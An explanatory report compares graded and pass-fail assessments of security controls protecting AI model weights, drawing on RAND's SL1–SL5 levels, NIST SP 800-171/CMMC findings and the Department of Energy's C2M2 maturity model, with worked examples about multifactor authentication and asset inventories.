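# Graded and Pass-Fail Judgments of Security Controls for AI Model Weights

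## Model weights, security controls and RAND's five security levels

A security assessment checks whether an organization has put in place the protections it should have. The assessor records a finding for each measure on a list. Some methods allow only two findings, met and not met, and so produce a pass-fail judgment. Others produce a graded judgment by placing each measure on an ordered scale of how fully it is implemented. The choice matters for companies that develop advanced AI because the theft of a model could harm people far outside the company, and because policymakers who deal with these companies need a way to tell how well the models are protected.

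### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode an AI model's capabilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, turns text into more text through a long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are numbers used in those operations, and training adjusts them until the output becomes useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, published the report in May 2024 (RAND, 2024).

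Training is the expensive part. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas it estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to use the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

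Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. While a company offers a model only as an online service, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can log the request, refuse it or close the account. It can't monitor or control a copy running on someone else's machines. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that when developers publish weights on purpose, users can run the models on their own hardware, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. Stolen weights could also spread over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that leaves no single party in control. NTIA cites the company Mistral AI's release of Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent as an example of how published weights spread.

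RAND counts at least one case, and perhaps two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A company can't replace stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password, so only the protection in place on the day of the attack helps.

Weights are easier to defend in one respect because they are a large, discrete digital object. The files run to terabytes, so unauthorized copying is easier to notice. Most people who use a model never need to read the raw numbers, so a company can keep the weights on a few servers behind restricted interfaces. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's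 memories and can leak in a short chat. With weights, an assessor can at least try to list every copy and every route to it.

### Controls, and who checks them

A control is one security measure that an organization has to carry out. Controls differ a good deal in kind. At RAND's lowest level, one is a device setting that locks screens after a short idle period, for example 60 seconds. Another is a rule that staff may not share accounts or devices. A third is a recurring task with a deadline, which requires the IT team to apply software updates within two weeks of release, or within a month if that would be difficult or risky. A fourth is a security team's capacity to detect and contain a rudimentary breach, though the team may be only one person. It is much easier to establish whether a laptop locks its screen than whether a team could contain a breach it has never had.

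Security practitioners also layer controls, an approach called defense-in-depth, so that if one layer fails, another can still protect the weights. A finding about a single control is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a thief would succeed.

In a self-assessment, an organization judges its own controls, while in an outside assessment another party does so, such as an audit firm, a customer or a government body. At RAND's lowest security level, the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year, and the next level adds mandatory external reviews. Looking for flaws differs slightly from recording the state of each control, but either can be done by insiders or outsiders. RAND accepts that insiders know the systems and hold information that the company could not responsibly share with strangers. It worries about purely internal judgment because the idiosyncratic view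 of one security team can affect people well beyond the company.

A company can judge its own security controls or have an outside auditor do it, and either can give a grade or a pass-fail result.

### The five levels

RAND defines each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at that level would stop. It sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation, and each level corresponds to one category. The figures below are the upper bounds that Nevo and colleagues give for one operation.

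| Level | Definition of the outcome | Attackers included | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
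| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3) | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4) | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
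| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades |

The descriptions of resources define the categories, and the names are only illustrations. OC3, the most mixed of the five, groups criminal gangs with a company's own employees on the grounds that robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

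Each category includes the capacities of those below it, and RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. An operation with thirty people and $3 million is beyond OC3 but well short of the top of OC4. A system slightly below SL4 might or might not stop such an operation. The levels have whole numbers, but security varies by degree, so a company will often fall between two of them.

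RAND defines the levels cautiously. The first four describe only what a system can "likely" do, and three of the five cover "most" operations of the relevant kind. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim a system offers this protection. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He also notes that a company stopping at SL2 has not secured its models against cybercrime syndicates or insiders.

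### How RAND arrived at them

The levels are based on expert opinion, which the researchers checked against known attacks where they could. RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the others came from national security agencies, the information security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. The researchers used the literature and these interviews to compile 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights. The vectors range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and attackers have already used the great majority of them somewhere.

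The experts then helped to score how feasible each vector is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1-type protection. The researchers put each measure in the level that matches the lowest category of attacker with a score above 1 on the vector the measure defends against. In the scores that Nevo and colleagues print, finding and exploiting a "zero-day", a software flaw still unknown to the vendor, scores 1 for amateurs and 2 for OC2, so defenses against it should begin at SL2. Side-channel attacks, which include reading secrets from the signals that equipment unintentionally gives off, score 1 for the first three categories and 2 for OC4. Defenses against them should therefore begin at SL4, and the list first includes protection against the simplest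 emanation attacks at that level.

This rule was only a starting point. RAND revised the lists over several rounds of expert comment, partly to account for how measures interact. It describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts agreed strongly on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor who finds every SL4 measure in place therefore has less reason to believe the system provides the intended protection than one who finds every SL2 measure in place, however careful their assessments.

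### Outcome and benchmark

Each level has an outcome and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. The outcome describes which attackers a system can likely thwart. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for a system with that outcome. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL2 requires an organization to have implemented all the SL1 controls, and each higher level likewise requires the controls from the level below it.

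An assessor can check a benchmark by examining settings, logs, contracts and buildings, but cannot inspect the outcome this way. Red-teaming, in which a company hires experts to attack its own systems, gives some evidence about the outcome, but a failed attack shows only that a particular team did not get in on that occasion with the resources it had.

How closely a company follows a benchmark may also not match how secure it is. A company may miss items on the list because it reaches the same protection by slightly different means. RAND allows for this, and treats a benchmark as a way to notice when an organization consistently falls short of what experts would expect. More worryingly, a system with comprehensive security in every other respect can still lose its weights if a second, less protected copy exists somewhere on the network. RAND adds that extra investment against one category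 of attack does not compensate for gaps in another. For example, excellent software security does not protect against an employee who takes bribes.

For these reasons, RAND warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They should inform security teams' decisions but not replace them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give much the same warning about the parallel benchmarks for know-how that they published two years later. RAND also says that assessing which real systems conform to a level is difficult and even controversial.

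RAND still expects organizations to use the lists to judge whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level, and it recommends that a company have "mature and effective versions" of one level's controls before it spends heavily on the next. Both tests are matters of degree. A compliance regime would need a rule for deciding how much is enough, which RAND did not set out to write.

An assessor has to decide how to record a security measure that is only half done. For example, the SL1 list requires multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for every device and account with sensitive access. A company with 200 such accounts might have turned it on for 100 of them and scheduled the rest for next quarter. "Not met" would be accurate, but the assessor would write the same about a company that had done nothing. "Half implemented" would also be accurate, though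 a thief may need only one of the remaining 100 accounts.

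## How a control is judged met or not met

To judge whether the company with 200 accounts meets a requirement, an assessor usually splits the requirement into smaller statements, collects evidence on each, and combines the answers into one finding of "met" or "not met". The US government has documented this method in detail and applies it to its defense contractors.

### From requirement to finding

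The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, and a companion volume on how to assess them, SP 800-53A. It also publishes a shorter pair, SP 800-171 and SP 800-171A, for companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is not classified but still needs safeguarding. The assessment procedure is much the same in both pairs.

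Judging a control starts with the requirement, a sentence about what the organization has to do. A requirement often contains several duties, so NIST breaks each requirement into assessment objectives, which are separate statements that an assessor can find true or false. The 110 requirements in the second revision of SP 800-171 yield 320 objectives.

The assessor then gathers evidence in three ways, which NIST calls examine, interview and test. Examining means reading documents, settings and logs. Interviewing means asking the people who run a control how it works, and testing means operating the control to see whether it does what it should. For the screen lock on RAND's SL1 list, an assessor could read the device policy and ask an administrator how the setting reaches each laptop. The policy shows only what the company intends, so the assessor could also leave a laptop idle for 60 seconds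 to see whether the lock works, at least on that laptop.

NIST does not expect an assessor to use every method on every objective, and it leaves open how closely to look and how many items to check. These choices matter a good deal when one unprotected account is enough to fail a requirement. If one account in 200 is unprotected and the assessor tests ten at random, the chance of missing it is 95%. An assessor who misses it will record the requirement as met, just like one who tested all 200 and found nothing wrong.

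In the last step, the assessor records a finding for each statement, which under SP 800-53A is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The negative finding is deliberately broad, covering both weaknesses the assessor found and cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. NIST lets organizations sort negative findings by severity, so a graded judgment can follow the pass-fail one.

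The US Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) built the method into its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to pass an assessment to win certain contracts. CMMC has three levels, unrelated to RAND's five. The final rule (Department of Defense, 2024) sets 15 basic requirements for Level 1 and the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 for Level 2, and adds 24 more for Level 3. Assessors at Level 2 follow SP 800-171A, according to *CMMC Level 2* by the law firm McDermott.

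The rule allows three findings. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the relevant section in the government's online code of regulations, defines them as follows:

- MET: the evidence satisfies all applicable objectives of the requirement.
- NOT MET: the evidence fails to satisfy one or more applicable objectives.
- NOT APPLICABLE: the requirement or objective does not apply at the time of the assessment.

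Evidence has to be in final form, so an assessor cannot accept working papers, drafts or unapproved policies. Even a good access policy doesn't count as evidence until the company has adopted it.

### The authentication requirement, worked through

Requirement 3.5.3 of SP 800-171 concerns multifactor authentication. It covers privileged accounts, meaning those with powers that ordinary users lack, such as an administrator's. These need it whether the user logs in at the machine itself (local access) or from elsewhere (network access). For ordinary accounts, the requirement covers only network access. SP 800-171A turns this into four objectives:

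- (a) the organization has identified its privileged accounts;
- (b) multifactor authentication is in place for local access to privileged accounts;
- (c) multifactor authentication is in place for network access to privileged accounts;
- (d) multifactor authentication is in place for network access to ordinary accounts.

Suppose the company has 200 accounts, 20 of which belong to administrators, and has turned on multifactor authentication for those 20 and for 80 of the ordinary accounts.

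For objective (a), the assessor examines the company's list of privileged accounts, asks the administrators how an account gets onto it, and compares the list with the accounts on the live system. The two match, so (a) holds. For (b), the assessor asks an administrator to log in at a server with only a password, and the login fails. For (c), the administrator tries again from another machine on the network and fails again. For (d), several employees try to log in to ordinary accounts over the network with only a password, and some succeed.

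Three objectives are met and one is not, so the requirement is NOT MET. The finding would be the same whether the company had protected 199 of the accounts or none. C2M2, the US Department of Energy's maturity model, would let an assessor distinguish these cases because it offers four answers for each practice.

The finding is strict, but for each objective marked NOT MET, the assessor has to document why the evidence does not conform. The notes on this company would therefore show that the gap concerns network access to 100 ordinary accounts and that the administrators' accounts are in order, details that a reader who sees only the finding would miss.

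An unfinished requirement is NOT MET, even if the company intends to finish it next quarter. Under the rule, a contractor may put some failed requirements into a plan of action and milestones and then has 180 days to fix them, but a requirement in such a plan is still NOT MET.

A MET finding applies only to the requirement as worded, so it can also cover less than it seems to. None of the four objectives covers local access to an ordinary account. A researcher with an ordinary account could log in at her own workstation with only a password, and the company could still pass. RAND's SL1 measure makes no such exception, so if that workstation gave access to the weights, the company would meet requirement 3.5.3 but not RAND's measure.

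### When an incomplete control counts as met

CMMC also lets some controls pass even though they are not fully in place. The most important case is a temporary deficiency, a fault the company is already correcting. The assessor records the requirement as MET if the company addresses the fault in an "operational plan of action", reviews the fault, and can show progress.

The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that these operational plans typically deal with problems that arise after a company first implements a requirement. They have no fixed deadline. The history of a gap therefore matters as well as its size.

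| State of the 200 accounts | Objectives with a gap | Finding for 3.5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No multifactor authentication and no list of privileged accounts | (a), (b), (c), (d) | NOT MET |
| On for the 20 administrators only | (d) | NOT MET |
| On for all except one ordinary account, where the company never set it up | (d) | NOT MET |
| On for all last month; a faulty update has since turned it off for 100 ordinary accounts, and the company is making documented progress on a repair | (d), as a temporary deficiency | MET |
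| On for all 200 | None | MET |

A thief with stolen passwords would find 100 open accounts at the company in the fourth row and one at the company in the third, yet the company in the fourth row passes. One argument for this is that updates break things in every organization, so a scheme that failed a company for each fault would mostly measure luck in the timing of the assessment. The company in the fourth row has also shown that it can get the control working and notice when it stops, which a company still installing the control has not. But this means that MET does not always describe the protection in place on the assessment date, and that protection may be what matters for model weights.

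The department's guidance leaves the fourth row open to some argument. If the assessment reveals a significant change to a system, and the assessor finds a requirement NOT MET because of it, the company has to fix the gap within the 180 days. A fault that affects half the accounts could be judged either a properly managed deficiency or a failed requirement, depending partly on how well the company has documented it and partly on the assessor's judgment.

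An enduring exception is a lasting gap on equipment that the company can't reasonably bring into compliance. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a security firm's summary of the rule, gives as examples medical devices, test equipment, and systems that must copy the configuration of equipment already in the field. If the company describes the exception and any mitigations in its system security plan, the document that explains how it carries out each requirement, the assessor records MET. The equipment itself may be no safer than before, but the company has declared the gap and, ideally, added protections around the equipment.

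An objective found NOT APPLICABLE counts the same as one found MET. The rule's example is a requirement to separate publicly accessible systems from internal ones, which does not apply to a company with no public systems. This is reasonable, but the result then depends partly on the decision about what applies.

A contractor can also ask the department's chief information officer to accept a different measure as equally effective. If the officer has agreed and nothing in the environment has changed, the assessor records MET. RAND's benchmarks also allow such substitutes, but under CMMC a named official decides in advance whether to accept them, so the assessor does not have to compare the two measures.

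The assessment scope is set before any of these decisions, and an assessor judges objectives only for the systems inside it. For Level 2, the scope depends on where the company processes, stores or transmits controlled unclassified information. A similar scheme for model weights would need a scope that includes every system holding a copy, because the findings would not apply to systems outside it.

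### Two requirements with partial credit

The rule gives credit for partial implementation "only in limited cases". Multifactor authentication is one of the two at Level 2. According to the eCFR, companies typically introduce it first for remote and privileged users, who are fewer and more critical, and then for everyone else. A company that has covered only its remote and privileged users loses fewer points in the department's scoring than one that has not started.

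The other is encryption. Contractors have to protect controlled unclassified information with encryption validated under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which means the product has passed a government-approved testing program. A company that uses unvalidated encryption loses fewer points than one that does not encrypt the information at all.

With multifactor authentication, only some users have the control. With encryption, the control may reach every file, but the company lacks the required assurance that it was built properly. In both cases the adjustment affects only the score. The requirement is still NOT MET because an objective is unsatisfied.

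The stated reason for treating these two requirements differently is that they can be "partially effective even if not completely or properly implemented". That is surely true of many other requirements. A company that installs software updates on 95% of its machines is more secure than one that installs none, but it gets no comparable credit. The two exceptions look more like a practical concession to how companies introduce these controls than a principle about which controls can be partly met. They do show that the department had to define the halfway point in advance when it wanted to recognize a half-finished control. A rule that let assessors decide how much "partial" was worth would have been simpler to write, but harder to apply consistently at thousands of companies.

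### Why CMMC no longer assesses maturity

CMMC once required more than working controls. The Department of Defense announced the program in 2019 to move away from letting contractors vouch for their own security, and published the first version, CMMC 1.0, in September 2020. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), the proposed version of the current rule, describes CMMC 1.0 as a "tiered model of practices and processes". The practices were security measures like the one 3.5.3 requires. The processes concerned institutionalization, or how far a company had documented, funded, assigned and reviewed its practices so that they would last.

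CMMC 1.0 had five levels, with more demanding process requirements at higher levels. At Level 2, a company needed a written policy and documented practices for each area of security. Level 3 added a plan with resources behind it, and Level 4 added reviews of whether the practices were effective. At Level 5, the company had to standardize and improve its approach across the organization. A contractor could therefore have every required security measure running and still miss Level 3 because it lacked a plan or the resources to maintain them.

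The department then received about 750 public comments and began an internal review in March 2021. In November 2021 it announced CMMC 2.0, which cut the five levels to three and dropped the maturity processes and the practices unique to CMMC.

The department gives five goals for the revision: to safeguard sensitive information, to enforce security standards as threats change, to "ensure accountability while minimizing barriers to compliance", to encourage a collaborative security culture, and to keep public trust. None of them mentions maturity processes. The goal about barriers comes closest to explaining their removal, because each process was one more thing a contractor had to prove. Level 2 kept 110 requirements that contractors handling this information already had to meet under existing contract terms. The revised program mostly checks whether they have met them, which is easier to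 justify to a small manufacturer than a new duty to show that its security is well managed. This explanation is an inference from the goals, and the department does not give it as a reason for the change.

Under the current rule, two companies can both be judged MET on 3.5.3 even if they differ in how well they can maintain the control. One might have a staffed team that reviews its accounts each month, while at the other a single engineer set everything up before the assessor arrived and is about to leave. CMMC 1.0 could have distinguished between them at its higher levels.

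CMMC still addresses whether controls last, but it now does so in other ways. One of the 110 requirements is that a company write a system security plan and update it periodically, and an assessor can't complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan. Contractors repeat the assessment every year at Level 1 and every three years at Levels 2 and 3. In between, a senior official has to affirm each year that the company still complies. This affirmation has some force because companies have faced legal cases over false claims about their security. These requirements give a company a reason to keep its controls working and a deadline for the next check, but they don't measure how well it manages those controls.

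### Where CMMC stood at the end of 2026

CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts on November 10, 2025. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due a year later, was to require an outside assessor for many contractors handling controlled unclassified information. The Defense Department had estimated that about 8,350 medium and large companies would eventually need an outside Level 2 assessment.

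On July 13, 2026, the Department of Defense suspended the second phase of CMMC. The National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that two memoranda put all pending and future milestones on hold "until further notice" and set up a task force to review the program in 60 days. On September 3, the department ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* from MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

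The main complaint was cost. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If those figures are right, a small business that judges its own controls still pays about two-thirds as much as one that needs an outside assessor.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, raised a different objection in September. "Compliance equals a point in time check of where are you right now," she said, distinguishing it from security. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that no longer assesses maturity processes, but it applies to graded findings as well as pass-fail ones. A grade for how completely a company has implemented multifactor authentication also goes out of date when someone changes the settings.

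Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-running problems. The second phase was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18. Their main request, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes it, was about scope. They said government offices and larger contractors mark controlled information inconsistently, so a company may have to secure a whole package of data and every system that handles it when only a small part needs protection. One witness, the head of a five-person company, had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. He asked the department to apply its standard to the information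 that matters, without lowering it.

Since the suspension, most contractors have had their own employees decide whether 3.5.3 is MET. The requirements for protecting the information and the standard for judging whether they are met have not changed. Contractors still assess themselves against the second revision of SP 800-171, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

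## How the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model grades a practice

C2M2 has two four-step scales. The maturity indicator levels (MILs) run from 0 to 3 and describe a domain, which is an area of security such as managing access or responding to incidents. The other scale describes a single practice and runs from Not Implemented to Fully Implemented. The scales are easy to confuse, partly because the model also lists each practice under a MIL to show how advanced it is, so multifactor authentication could be a "MIL2 practice" at a company that has never turned it on.

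### The four answers

The Department of Energy developed C2M2 with electricity, oil and gas companies and first released it in 2012. Organizations in any industry can use it. Version 2.1, from June 2022, was still the latest in November 2026, according to the department's web page, *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)*. This version has 356 practices in 10 domains. Each domain groups its practices under several objectives, and each practice has a short code. For example, ASSET-1a is the first practice under the first objective of the domain on managing assets, changes and configurations.

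For each practice, the organization picks one of four answers. The definitions below come from the Department of Energy's *Version 2.1 Self-Evaluation Cheat Sheet*, a two-page summary for the people who choose the answers.

| Answer | Definition | Counts as performed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Implemented | "Complete; the practice is performed as written" | Yes |
| Largely Implemented | "Complete but with a recognized opportunity for improvement" | Yes |
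| Partially Implemented | "Incomplete; there are multiple opportunities for improvement" | No |
| Not Implemented | "Absent; the practice is not performed by the organization" | No |

The answers usually come from a workshop. A facilitator goes through the practices one by one, employees who know the work discuss each one, and someone records the answer and the reasons for it. The Department of Energy tells organizations to set aside at least eight hours. That minimum allows about 80 seconds for each of the 356 practices, enough to ask the person responsible but not to test anything. An organization can also adapt the model for a more rigorous evaluation.

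### From answers to a level

To reach a MIL in a domain, an organization has to perform every practice listed at that level and at the levels below it. Under the Department of Energy's model, a practice counts as performed if the answer is Fully or Largely Implemented. The other two possible answers, Partially and Not Implemented, both count as not performed.

The ASSET domain has 36 practices, 5 of them at MIL1, 18 at MIL2 and 13 at MIL3. The first eight are mostly about the inventory of equipment and software. Suppose an AI developer evaluates the part of its business that trains and runs its models, and answers as follows.

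| Practice | Listed at | What it requires | State at the company | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET-1a | MIL1 | An inventory of the assets important to the work under evaluation | Covers all the training and serving machines | Fully |
| ASSET-1b | MIL2 | The inventory includes assets an attacker could use | Covers administrators' laptops, but needs a clearer label for them | Largely |
| ASSET-1c | MIL2 | The company ranks the assets by defined criteria, including importance | Done | Fully |
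| ASSET-1d | MIL2 | The criteria consider how far an attacker could use each asset | Done for servers, but not for laptops or network equipment | Partially |
| ASSET-1e | MIL2 | The inventory has details useful for security, such as location and owner | All recorded, in a format that is slow to search | Largely |
| ASSET-1f | MIL3 | The inventory includes every asset | Phones, printers and some test machines are missing | Partially |
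| ASSET-1g | MIL3 | The company updates the inventory periodically and after defined events | Done | Fully |
| ASSET-1h | MIL3 | The company destroys or securely removes data before it reuses or retires equipment | Never done | Not Implemented |

If the company has also fully implemented the other 28 practices in the domain, it performs 33 of the 36. The domain is still only at MIL1, because ASSET-1d is a MIL2 practice with the answer Partially.

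Many changes to the answers would leave the company at MIL1. For example, it could improve ASSET-1b and ASSET-1e to Fully, or let ASSET-1d slip to Not Implemented. If it improved ASSET-1d to Largely, it would reach MIL2. It would then need at least Largely on both ASSET-1f and ASSET-1h to reach MIL3.

If ASSET-1a dropped to Partially, the domain would fall to MIL0, even though the company would still perform 32 of the 36 practices. The model's summary of the levels describes MIL0 as "Practices are not performed", which would be quite misleading here. The cheat sheet's description, that the organization has not achieved MIL1, is more accurate.

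For model weights, the most serious gap in the table may be ASSET-1h, since a discarded drive could still hold a copy. But that gap does not affect the company's level until the company fixes ASSET-1d. A level shows that at least one practice at the next level is missing, but not how many are missing or how much they matter.

The full report from the self-evaluation tool keeps this information. For each domain and level, it charts the number of practices that received each answer, and it lists every practice marked Partially or Not Implemented. In one sample chart from the Department of Energy, the domain on managing the security program has 24 practices, of which 3 are Fully, 12 Largely, 7 Partially and 2 Not Implemented. The chart shows that nine practices are keeping the domain from MIL3, a number that the level alone doesn't reveal.

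### Where the cut-off falls

In C2M2, a Largely Implemented practice is complete, but the organization knows of a way to improve it. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "largely". An inventory that lists 80% of the machines it should list is incomplete, so it should be graded Partially Implemented. The cut-off between Largely and Partially is therefore close to the line between met and not met, and an organization can't reach a level by half-finishing many practices.

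In its Self-Evaluation Guide, the Department of Energy warns that participants may start with different ideas of what Largely and Partially Implemented mean, and tells the facilitator to settle this early. It suggests asking how many actions the organization would have to take before the practice was Fully Implemented. If the answer is one, or if the group thinks the remaining actions are minor, the practice is Largely Implemented. If the answer is more than one, the practice may be Largely or Partially Implemented, depending on the number, but the department doesn't set a threshold.

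In the guide's own example, ARCHITECTURE-1b calls for the organization to establish and maintain a strategy for its security architecture. If the strategy exists but nobody routinely updates it, the guide suggests that participants consider a rating of Largely, even though half of the practice, read literally, is missing. An assessor using NIST's method would probably split "established" and "maintained" into separate statements, find the second one false and record NOT MET. So C2M2's cut-off is somewhat more lenient than a pass-fail judgment, despite the strict definition.

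The definition and the question about actions can conflict, as the company with 200 accounts shows. If the company has turned on multifactor authentication for 199 accounts, the practice is incomplete, but one small action would finish it, so a group would probably answer Largely. Under CMMC, the result would be NOT MET. If the company has turned it on for 100 accounts, the definition points to Partially. But if an administrator could turn it on for the other 100 by changing one setting, only one action remains and the question points to Largely, even though half of the accounts are open to a thief with a stolen password.

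The definition should probably take priority, because the department offers the question only as a useful technique. But a group that wants to reach the next level has a reason to prefer the question, which measures how much work is left. That can differ a lot from how much an attacker could exploit. Each group also decides for itself what the two answers mean. This can keep the answers consistent within one evaluation, but a practice with the same gap might count as performed at one company and not at another.

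### The approach and management progressions

A domain moves up the levels through two kinds of progress, which the Department of Energy calls the approach progression and the management progression.

The approach progression concerns how complete, thorough or developed an activity is. At MIL1, the asset inventory can take any form and need only include the assets important to the work under evaluation. At MIL2, it must also include assets that an attacker could use, and record details about them. At MIL3, it must include everything and stay up to date. C2M2 thus handles much of the question of completeness through separate practices, so the same inventory can correctly be rated Fully Implemented for ASSET-1a and Partially Implemented for ASSET-1f.

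NIST and C2M2 both split requirements into narrower parts, but C2M2 orders them from basic to advanced, and an organization can earn a level by completing the basic ones.

The management progression concerns institutionalization, which CMMC 1.0 also assessed. The department reasons that a well-established activity is more likely to continue over time and under stress, and to give consistent results. MIL1 has no management practices, and an organization may carry out its MIL1 practices "ad hoc", meaning they depend mainly on the initiative and experience of a person or team. Capable people can still get good results this way, but the organization may find those results hard to repeat.

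Management practices begin at MIL2. In the ASSET domain, MIL2 requires documented procedures and adequate people, funding and tools. MIL3 requires policies, assigned responsibility, staff with the right skills, and regular evaluation of whether the activities are effective. The other domains have similar requirements.

C2M2 can therefore distinguish a company with a staffed security team from one that relies on a single engineer who is leaving, which CMMC can no longer do. Both companies could answer "Fully" for multifactor authentication, but the second would probably lack the documented procedures and adequate staff that MIL2 requires, so its access domain would stay at MIL1.

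This distinction is rather coarse, because each management practice covers a whole domain. When participants answer whether the company has documented procedures for the ASSET domain, they must consider its inventory, configurations and handling of changes together. The answer can't show that the company has a good procedure for one of these and none for another. A MIL also combines the two progressions. A domain might be at MIL1 because its protections are basic or because its excellent protections are undocumented, and the difference matters a great deal to a company that expects an attack next week.

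### Disputed answers

Participants choose each answer by consensus, which the Department of Energy defines as every participant feeling heard and being able to support the answer, even if some don't agree with it. The facilitator is supposed to be neutral and to draw out quieter members. If the group can't reach consensus, the facilitator can put the practice on a "parking lot" list and come back to it later.

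Consensus brings in knowledge that a single assessor might not have. An engineer may know, for example, that a test machine was never added to the inventory, but may hesitate to contradict a manager in front of colleagues. The guide asks for a senior sponsor whom participants accept as being in charge of their work, and recommends that the sponsor attend the whole workshop. Having such a sponsor there probably helps get the right people to attend, but may make some of them less frank.

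Some of the guide's rules limit what a group can claim. The answer has to describe the practice on the day of the workshop, so planned and half-finished projects don't count. Neither does a practice the organization has let lapse, such as a disaster recovery plan that is too old to use. Some practices also depend on others. For instance, THREAT-2j requires the organization to use predefined states of operation when it responds to threats, and SITUATION-3g covers defining those states. An organization that has not defined any should not answer Largely or Fully for THREAT-2j.

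C2M2 grades a practice as it stands on the day of the workshop, which is stricter in one respect than CMMC. CMMC allows a score of MET while a company repairs a control that a faulty update has turned off for half its accounts. A C2M2 workshop group would treat the repair as an unfinished project, record it in the notes, and probably answer Partially until it was done.

Participants use the same four answers when an outside supplier carries out a practice, and the Department of Energy advises them to get the answer from someone who knows how the supplier does it. This would matter to an AI developer that keeps its weights on rented servers.

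### Targets

An organization that uses C2M2 chooses its own targets, which can be a MIL for each domain, an answer for each practice, or a mix of the two. The Department of Energy recommends domain targets mainly to organizations that already perform the practices well and want to keep doing so. Targets for individual practices often better suit an organization that wants to improve its security overall.

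The department discourages organizations from aiming for the highest level everywhere. It says they often aim too high because they believe they need MIL3 in every domain to be effective, and that this can raise costs without much benefit. Largely Implemented may provide enough protection at a lower cost than Fully Implemented. An organization may even reasonably leave a practice Partially or Not Implemented if the practice adds nothing of value. The department's only general expectation is that a company of any size should be able to reach MIL1 in all 10 domains.

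A Partially Implemented practice may therefore be unfinished or deliberately left at that level, and the grade alone does not show which. A power company can sensibly weigh the cost of a practice against its own risks. This reasoning is weaker for a company protecting model weights, because much of the harm from a theft could fall on outsiders who have no say in the company's security targets.

### Combining several parts of a company

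C2M2 calls the part of an organization under evaluation the "function", which might be a department, a site or a single system. The Department of Energy recommends choosing a function that manages its security in much the same way throughout, since two groups with different practices would otherwise have to compromise on one answer. If this problem comes up during a workshop, the facilitator can split the evaluation in two.

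A large company may then want to combine the results for several functions. The guide offers three methods for each domain: the lowest MIL, a simple average, or an average weighted by importance. Suppose an AI developer's access domain is at MIL1 in its research group and MIL3 in both the group that serves customers and its office systems. The lowest level is 1 and the simple average is about 2.3. If research counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the weighted average is 2.

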